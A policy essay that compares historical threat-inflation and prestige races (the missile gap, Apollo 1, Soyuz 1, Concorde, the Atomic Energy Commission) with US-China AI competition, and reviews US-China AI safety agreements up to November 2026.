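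The Allies discovered their mistake gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. A conference abstract, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, discusses a claim that a British spy, Paul Rosbaud, had reported this a year earlier, but finds little documentation for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule it out. That November, an Allied team searching captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

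The Manhattan Project continued even though there was no German bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos after learning this. The United States then used its bombs against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either.

### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who writes about nuclear strategy, tells the story in a book chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The analysts worked out the bomber factory's floor space from wartime German aerial photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice and that the Soviets would build a second factory. They also assumed that the Soviets wanted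 to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The official estimate in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years, and the Air Force at one point predicted up to 800.

CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force thought, and that the official forecast was therefore about twice as high as it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also had a reason to prefer the higher forecast, because a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the economists.

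The economists won the argument in late 1957, and the Soviet Union built only 93 Bison bombers in all. By then the United States had expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, though it would probably have wanted many of them anyway.

### The missile gap

The economists won partly because the Air Force no longer needed the bomber forecast. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in their forecast and kept the number 500. Declassified documents show that American estimates of the Soviet force then fell.

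| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

In August 1960 the U.S. intelligence agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They still offered three forecasts for mid-1963, which appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army and Navy favoured the forecast of 200 launchers, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. The Air Force would get the money for American ICBMs, so each service preferred the forecast that suited its budget.

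Army intelligence complained that the other agencies were ignoring the lack of evidence. A 1968 review, released in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), says the estimates "grossly overestimated" the Soviet programme. Analysts had decided that the Soviets could have missiles even if there was no firm evidence of them. Some officers in the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

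Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, was the loudest public advocate of the missile gap claim. One of his sources was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. In August 1958 Lanphier told the CIA's director that the Soviets must have tested far more than the six ICBMs the agency had counted, because nobody could deploy hundreds of missiles after so few tests. He was right that the count was inconsistent with the forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the error was in the forecast.

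Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. But he could not tell Symington about the U-2 spy planes that photographed Soviet territory. After 1958, analysts at RAND, who advised the Air Force, received only the Air Force's estimates. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

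Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported the following spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. Yet the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), issued that June, put the force at 50 to 100 launchers, while the Air Force claimed at least 120 and the Army and Navy "no more than a few". A September estimate, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), sharply corrected the figure. It explained that Moscow had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

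Belfield and Ruhl quote the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, though the CIA's review says even that was somewhat high. Ellsberg's number may be closer to the truth, but American intelligence was less certain at the time than he suggests. The Air Force still disagreed with the estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50.

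After the Soviet successes of 1957, the fear led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and kept building after September 1961.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, records that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet government broke it by building a huge new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war.

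Soviet leaders apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the American government had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s by feeding Moscow false stories about a secret American programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced an existing suspicion. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

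But a false belief cannot explain the whole programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to about 1928, when Soviet leaders remembered how typhus and other diseases had devastated their armies. He dates the decision to expand it to between 1969 and 1971 and gives several causes. One was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists promised new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. They stood to gain from belief in the threat, as Convair did from belief in the missile gap.

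The evidence is also weaker than for the missile gap, because all the Soviet documents on the offensive programme remain classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas relied largely on interviews with people from the programme's civilian branch, who lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied it.

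### Hindsight and the cost of caution

Belfield and Ruhl accept much of the objection that these decisions are easy to call mistakes now that the archives are open. They think American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. The fear of Soviet missiles in 1957 was also reasonable, since the Soviets had tested an ICBM more than a year before the first fully successful American test. The objection is much weaker for what happened later, because the Americans kept going after they had good evidence that their rival was not racing as they had feared. They had that evidence by November 1944 in the first case and by September 1961 in the second.

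A critic can also argue that governments should prepare for the worst. If Germany had got the bomb first, Hitler might have won the war, whereas the Manhattan Project cost less than one percent of national income even in 1944. If racing always prevents defeat, it is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is racing exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the harm from racing needlessly and L is the harm from losing a real race. If C is a hundredth of L, a 1 percent chance is enough. If C is half of L, the chance must exceed one third.

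The argument therefore depends on how bad a needless race would be. Building nuclear weapons early was expensive, and it also brought forward the danger of nuclear war. Belfield and Ruhl note that without the Manhattan Project, the Soviets could not have stolen American secrets and built their own bomb so quickly. For AI, the harm could be very great if companies racing each other lost control of a powerful system. Someone who considers that unlikely can reasonably race on weaker evidence than someone who fears it.

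Belfield and Ruhl probably overstate the effect of the missile gap. They blame the American sprint to build missiles for hastening a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. But the Soviet Union had already tested an ICBM, and by about 1958 it was urgently developing a better one. American restraint might have delayed the large missile forces of the 1960s by a few years, but it would not have stopped ICBMs from being built.

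### Rivals who did better than expected

Belfield and Ruhl chose their cases because leaders had exaggerated the threat. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The head of US naval intelligence refused to believe in the Soviet bomb for years afterwards. According to Kaplan, his refusal was one reason the CIA and the Air Force ignored the Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles a decade later, although those estimates were less exaggerated than their own.

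German leaders also underestimated what America could do. They gave up on a wartime bomb partly because they thought nobody else was likely to succeed either. The Americans exaggerated what Germany was doing, although they were working from the same physics.

The biological weapons treaty is another example, since the United States gave up its own weapons while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11-4-63* (1963) reported no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. Within a few years, Moscow began a large build-up. The estimate may have been right about Moscow's intentions at the time, since governments change their minds, but its forecast soon misled anyone who relied on it.

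Four cases cannot show whether states overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them, and nobody seems to have counted. But the cases do show that analysts can get one part of a programme right and another badly wrong. The September 1961 estimate lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs but confirmed that Moscow had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, were more accurate about ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles, which suggests that assumptions mattered as much as the evidence.

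These examples suggest that leaders should ask what their estimate of a rival rests on, listen to dissenters whose interests differ, and reconsider the programme when the evidence changes. They do not justify a general suspicion of alarm about rivals.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Governments are again uncertain about what their rivals can do. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had that effect. A company may also have reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Sam Altman reportedly warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", for which intelligence agencies found no evidence. His warnings resemble Lanphier's claims about missile tests, although the CIA could count the tests Lanphier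 was arguing about.

Many people who assess the threat from Chinese AI have a stake in what they conclude, as Air Force analysts did. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how managers' need for funding and rivalry between the armed services lead to exaggerated promises about new weapons. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials and contractors had called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021. The article is about America's own weapons, but an official who overrates what a technology can soon do will probably also overrate the danger of a rival having it.

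The article treats AI as a different kind of technology from rail guns or lasers. It also argues that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If that applies to AI, officials could be wrong about the weapons China will have next year but still be right to worry about those it will have in the next decade.

Secrecy can prolong mistakes about AI too. Access to classified material made the RAND analysts more confident, but they saw only one side of an argument inside the government. The same could happen to officials who receive secret briefings on Chinese AI from a single agency or from a company that wants contracts. In her 2025 review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's related argument that secrecy can damage deliberation within governments and the trust that cooperation requires.

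### Where the comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works describe many differences between the two technologies, including the leading role of private companies in AI, AI's general usefulness and the difficulty of monitoring software. She argues that the comparison can still be valuable because it warns against failed policies and gives researchers precise terms for thinking about rivalry. Her sample cannot show whether nuclear history is a better guide than, say, aviation, because she included only works that engage with the nuclear case.

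The role of private companies matters most for Belfield and Ruhl's lesson. The American government built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany, so better intelligence could in principle have removed the reason for the project. American AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with each other for customers and investors, so they would still be racing even if there were proof that China had no AGI programme.

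AI also has commercial uses that ICBMs lack. A country that builds data centres against a threat that turns out to be imaginary can still use them for medicine, software and business, whereas most of the money spent on hundreds of unneeded missiles is wasted. A mistaken AI race would therefore waste less money than the missile gap did, though it could still lead developers to neglect safety.

Outsiders can test AI products in ways they could not test missiles. In 1958 no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and CIA scientists had to infer its size and weight from radar and radio signals. Today anyone can download leading Chinese open-weight models and measure what they can do. Researchers can also estimate the capacity of large data centres, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site at Horinger. These methods reveal much less about unreleased models or what a data centre is computing.

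Finally, China and the United States both build advanced AI, whereas Germany had no industrial bomb project, so the fear of a German bomb is a poor parallel for AI as a whole. The missile gap is a closer one, because the Soviet Union did have ICBMs and American officials were wrong about the number. The fear of a German bomb could only be a parallel to the narrower claim that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI.

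Belfield and Ruhl's remarks on AI show why it helps to separate these claims. Before DeepSeek released R1, they dismissed the "frothier warnings" about an AI gap with China and pointed to the lead that America and its allies had in chips, research and talent. The lead in computing power is still large, but the gap between the best models has shrunk to a few months. A reader who applied their reassurance to every part of the competition would have underestimated China's developers.

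An error like the missile gap would now most likely concern a secret project, since outsiders can check public models. Signs of such a project could include leading researchers who stop publishing, unexplained government spending, and chips going to data centres with no known customers. None of these would prove it exists, because companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. But officials who believe in such a project could say in advance which signs they expect to find and by when. In 1960, Air Force analysts could keep their estimate almost no matter how little evidence turned up, until satellites photographed the places where the missiles were supposed to be.

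## What did competing for prestige do to safety in earlier programmes?

The bomb and missile programmes grew mainly out of fear, while governments raced to reach the Moon and build a supersonic airliner mainly because they wanted the world to see them lead. Competing for prestige gives a government a reason to hurry, because an early success brings admiration, but also a reason to be careful or keep its failures secret, because a public disaster damages its standing.

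### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

President Eisenhower said in October 1957 that Sputnik had not made him more worried about national security. Many Americans still felt humiliated, and more so that December, when the rocket meant to launch America's first satellite exploded in front of television cameras. A NASA documentary history posted by The Black Vault credits the Sputnik crisis with spurring the creation of NASA in 1958. It also credits the flight of the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, with helping to spur the agency's huge expansion a few years later.

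Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, at first put off deciding on a Moon landing because it might cost more than $20 billion, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. A week after Gagarin's flight, while the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba was failing, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson how to catch up. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) wanted a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked whether people were working 24 hours a day on the existing programmes and, if not, why not.

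Johnson (1961) replied eight days later in *Evaluation of Space Program* that other countries would side with whichever power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He warned that unless America made a strong effort soon, the Soviet lead in influence over "men's minds" would become too large to overcome. He thought Americans could land on the Moon first, perhaps by 1966 or 1967. He mentioned safety once, recommending "every practical precaution" for the people who would fly.

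Kennedy was franker at a White House meeting in November 1962. The recording became public only in 2001, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, he tells NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought that, apart from defence, spending on space made sense only because the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system".

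Webb wanted to aim for a broader lead in space science and technology. Kennedy answered that Americans had been claiming such a lead for five years and nobody believed them. He compared it to a $125 million instrument at Stanford that was supposedly the best in the world, but someone had to remind him that it was a particle accelerator. A lead that nobody noticed was of little use to him, as we would expect of a leader who mainly wanted prestige.

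Kennedy also asked whether another $440 million would bring the landing forward by about six months, to May 1967. The head of crewed spaceflight thought the money would speed things up. Webb doubted it, and NASA's associate administrator, Robert Seamans, warned that a crash programme could lose more time than it saved once it ran into trouble. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like, and that landing on the basis of wild guesses could end in disaster. Kennedy left the funding question open.

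Kennedy's public deadline for the Moon landing was the end of the decade. *The NASA Position* records that the agency's leaders had advised him against committing to 1967. They set themselves a target of late 1967 or early 1968, almost two years before the deadline. In September 1963, the month he offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, Kennedy worried that the landing would "look like a stunt" without a military use, according to the JFK Library (2011).

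### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo capsule filled with pure oxygen. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds. Toxic gases killed all three men. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the pressure inside held it shut. No fire or medical teams were standing by, because nobody had classed the test as hazardous.

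The official inquiry into the Apollo 1 fire found signs of haste. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists 113 significant engineering orders that the contractor, North American Aviation, had not carried out when it delivered the capsule. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the fire, too late for staff to learn them properly. But the board concluded the revision had not contributed to the accident.

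The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed the fire on overconfidence. Astronauts had flown safely in pure oxygen throughout NASA's two earlier programmes, Mercury and Gemini. The race to the Moon cannot explain the choice of pure oxygen, because NASA had used it since its first crewed flight, 20 days before Kennedy announced his deadline for a Moon landing. The race does not easily explain the slow hatch either, because NASA had considered a faster one but feared that it might open by accident in space.

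The best evidence against the schedule comes from Webb. In November 1967 he told the committee that some improvements in the redesigned capsule were based on knowledge gained since the fire, and others on knowledge NASA already had but could not use "without major change in the whole schedule". He listed the removal of combustible material among the improvements, but did not say which kind of knowledge it was based on. NASA had received warnings, however. *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979), a NASA history, reports that an executive at General Electric wrote to the Apollo spacecraft manager in September 1966 about the danger of fires on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director complained about how hard it was to get hazardous materials out of the capsule.

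Historians still disagree about how much the deadline mattered. Gebhardt (2017), in *50 years on, reminders of Apollo 1 beckon a safer future*, considers the Apollo 1 fire the first lesson in what schedule pressure can do to spaceflight. *Chariots for Apollo* says schedules were "not the whole story". On the evidence, haste probably made the workmanship worse and left less time to act on warnings, but a slower programme that was just as confident in pure oxygen could have run the same fatal test.

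### An agency that investigated itself

Six of the eight members of the Apollo 1 review board worked for NASA. In The Space Review's *Capsule on fire*, Seamans recalls that NASA's leaders thought an internal inquiry would go more smoothly, and that they got the president and the chairmen of the main congressional committees to agree. *Moonport* (Benson and Faherty, 1978) reports that Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld questioned the lack of investigators from outside government. The board still harshly criticised NASA's engineering and safety precautions, and the Senate committee judged the board objective.

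The board's investigation was weaker on management. Congress learned the most important fact about management from a leak, which revealed that General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had written a severe critique of the contractor North American in late 1965. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, his team had "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments on schedule and performance. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the critique a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Seamans hinted that Mondale might mean one of NASA's regular reviews of contractors, and Webb later scolded Seamans for volunteering information.

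NASA maintained that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire. Senators Percy and Edward Brooke did not claim otherwise, but feared that without a disaster, important failings "might never have come to light".

### Soyuz 1

Three months after the Apollo 1 fire, Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA had completed ten Gemini missions. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that, of the three Soyuz craft engineers had earlier tried to fly without a crew, one was destroyed during re-entry, one exploded with its launch pad, and the third was found at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers still recommended that the next Soyuz carry a cosmonaut.

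Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party, wanted a flight soon. May Day was approaching, and the 50th anniversary of the Revolution was later that year. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that a launch would give Brezhnev something to boast about at a summit of allied leaders. At least three senior people objected and were outvoted. But Komarov himself was pressing to fly, according to the notes of Vasily Mishin, whose design bureau built Soyuz. Mishin later denied that deadlines had caused any errors.

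Komarov died because his main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve became tangled. None of the objectors had foreseen this, and four drop tests had not revealed it. But according to The Space Review, the next Soyuz, due to launch a day later with three men, had the same defect, so another uncrewed flight would probably have exposed it if the capsule had come down intact. The case against the schedule is stronger for Soyuz than for Apollo, because Soviet managers skipped an obvious test that might well have saved Komarov. Six weeks before the launch, the head of cosmonaut training had told Polish radio that the American astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste and that his own country was not in such a hurry.

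Ustinov, who had pressed for the flight, then set up and led the commission that investigated it. The authorities fired the head of the parachute organisation, and engineers redesigned the parachute container and polished its inner walls. Some people privately gave another explanation, which did not appear in print until the 1990s. They said factory staff had baked the capsule's heat protection without the covers on the parachute containers, which left the inside rough and sticky.

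### Why NASA still met the deadline

After the fire, NASA classed all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous, put rescue equipment on the launch pad and strictly limited flammable material in the capsule. North American designed a hatch that opened quickly. Both replaced the managers in charge of the spacecraft. NASA also created a flight safety office separate from the programme it checked, and Congress ordered NASA to appoint an outside safety panel. The Senate committee wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates", though it also defended the 1969 goal as a way to control time and costs.

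The first crewed Apollo flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968, but Neil Armstrong still walked on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline. NASA managed this partly because it had planned to finish early. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, shows that managers had tentatively scheduled a landing for the second half of 1968. The lunar lander, Saturn V rocket, computers and simulators were also running late, and the engineers working on them caught up while others rebuilt the capsule. Congress kept paying, although the estimated cost of the programme rose by $472 million to $23.2 billion.

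NASA continued to take risks. In December 1968 it sent three men around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry a crew, although the previous Saturn V had lost two engines in flight. The new safety arrangements did not last. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission found that NASA had again let schedule pressure build up and its safety organisation weaken.

### Three supersonic airliners

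Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. France wanted an aircraft industry that could compete with America's, and Britain wanted to show that it was a good European partner. In June 1963, Kennedy committed the United States to building a larger and faster airliner, one day after the American airline Pan Am announced that it had taken options to buy Concordes. The Soviet Union was developing its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. Western governments paid most of the cost of their programmes because private companies would not take the risk.

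The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* credits this lead partly to stolen Concorde blueprints and says that hurried development "came at a price". A Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing six crew members and eight people on the ground, as RFE/RL's *Soviet Icarus* recounts. Haste may have contributed, but Gateway to Russia's *Why did the Soviet supersonic passenger airplane stop flying?* says investigators never established the cause.

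Supersonic aircraft also create a sonic boom along their whole path, and each country treated objections to this differently. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction to the booms, and about a quarter of those surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Campaigners and scientists publicised the noise, the possible harm to the atmosphere and the cost. President Nixon argued that America had to keep its lead in air transport. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding the American supersonic airliner, the Senate by 51 to 46. The government had spent about $1 billion without a finished prototype.

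Britain and France faced similar objections but kept going. A new British government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause. The two countries spent at least $3.5 billion. By the first passenger flight in 1976, only the two countries' state airlines had taken up their orders, according to The New European's *The rise and fall of Concordski*. Foreign rules limited the noise more than domestic protest did. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and New York kept Concorde out until the courts intervened in 1977. Soviet authorities chose a sparsely populated route to Kazakhstan for the Tu-144, as RFE/RL notes, and residents had no parliament or free press to object through. The Tu-144's passenger service began in 1977 and ended the next year, after another fatal crash, on a test flight.

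Concorde shows that a prestige project can be safe. Its makers test-flew it for more than 5,000 hours, and it carried passengers for 24 years before its only fatal crash, in 2000. America's experience shows that losing such a race can do very little harm. Boeing, which would have built the American supersonic airliner, instead sold airlines the 747, which was slower but carried more people further at a lower cost.

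### One agency to promote and regulate

From 1954, US law gave the Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest by requiring it both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to decide whether those stations were safe. Prestige was one motive, since President Eisenhower wanted the world to associate America with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and not only with the bomb.

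In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers said they lacked the information to be sure that a new type of reactor near Detroit would not endanger the public. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice confidential. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring it to publish such advice. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, but no one was harmed.

In the early 1970s, public hearings revealed that some government researchers doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. By then few people trusted the Atomic Energy Commission to judge an industry it was supposed to promote. A 1974 law split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency. The oil crisis was another reason for the split, because the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy. Even after the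 split, a presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

### Which safeguards exist for AI?

How well these programmes dealt with danger depended partly on who investigated accidents, whether the regulator also had to promote the technology, how much the public learned, and whether a legislature could stop the work.

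| Safeguard | Apollo | Soyuz 1 | American AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inquiry | Partial: NASA investigated itself, but Congress held hearings | No: Ustinov led the inquiry | Partial: companies choose their own auditors |
| Separate regulator | No, but a safety office and an outside panel after the fire | No | No federal regulator for frontier models |
| Public accidents | Yes | The death, but not the details | Partial: companies disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026, and California requires reports of serious incidents |
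| Legislature able to stop the work | Yes, by refusing money | No | Yes, but only by passing a law |

None of these is necessary to fix a known defect, since Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container without them. They matter more when managers do not want to hear about a problem, or when the whole project may not be worth its risks.

CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it both to look for dangers in models and to oppose foreign rules that burden American technology. Unlike the commission, it cannot refuse anyone a licence, so it is less able to abuse its power or to protect the public.

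Congress also has less control over AI than it had over Apollo or the supersonic airliner. Those programmes needed public money every year, so opponents could end them by persuading either house to vote against the funding. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so to stop or slow it, campaigners for AI safety would need both houses to pass a law, and the president to sign it or Congress to override his veto.

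The space programmes also learned from accidents that killed a few people but left others able to correct the mistake. The AI break-ins of 2026 were also accidents that people could learn from and correct, and they led Amodei to call for slower development and the White House to seek promises from companies. If a more capable system could cause a catastrophe, developers would have to find its faults before the first serious accident. NASA failed to do this with a fire hazard its own research had described in 1964.

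## Can rivals that say they are racing still agree on safety?

An AI accident that starts in one country can cause damage in another, so even governments that want to beat each other have reason to exchange warnings. By American accounts, American and Chinese leaders have reached three understandings about AI since 2024. Both governments put the first two in writing, but the evidence for the third is mostly what American officials told reporters. None of the three limits how capable companies may make their models.

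### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended and reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* is more positive, saying that the meeting had no significant results but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk.

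On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. China's summary made the same point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The United States had already made this promise on its own in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. Asialink writes that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, and that success was uncertain because such talks would distance China somewhat from Russia.

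### An incident channel, September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. On 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

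After the visit, the two governments published lists of results that describe the AI agreement in almost the same words. The two countries would hold a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list.

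The lists differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in name doesn't affect safety, but it is a reason for caution whenever only one government reports an agreement.

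*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, also reports that Xi told Trump that people must keep control of AI and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. China did not list either point among the eight agreed results. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

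Neither government explained how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was running yet. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

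### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

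No written statement released after the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China published an account of the meeting, but the White House had not yet done so when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* compared the two sides' versions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) summarises the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

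| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | In only one government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US, in writing: the name "super intelligence". China, in writing: Xi's call for human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No matching texts | US, orally: humans in military decisions, and "joint guardrails". China, in writing: Xi's call for communication and human control |

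Xi's words fit Bessent's claim but only weakly confirm it, because Xi had been saying since July that AI in general must stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which military actions are "major".

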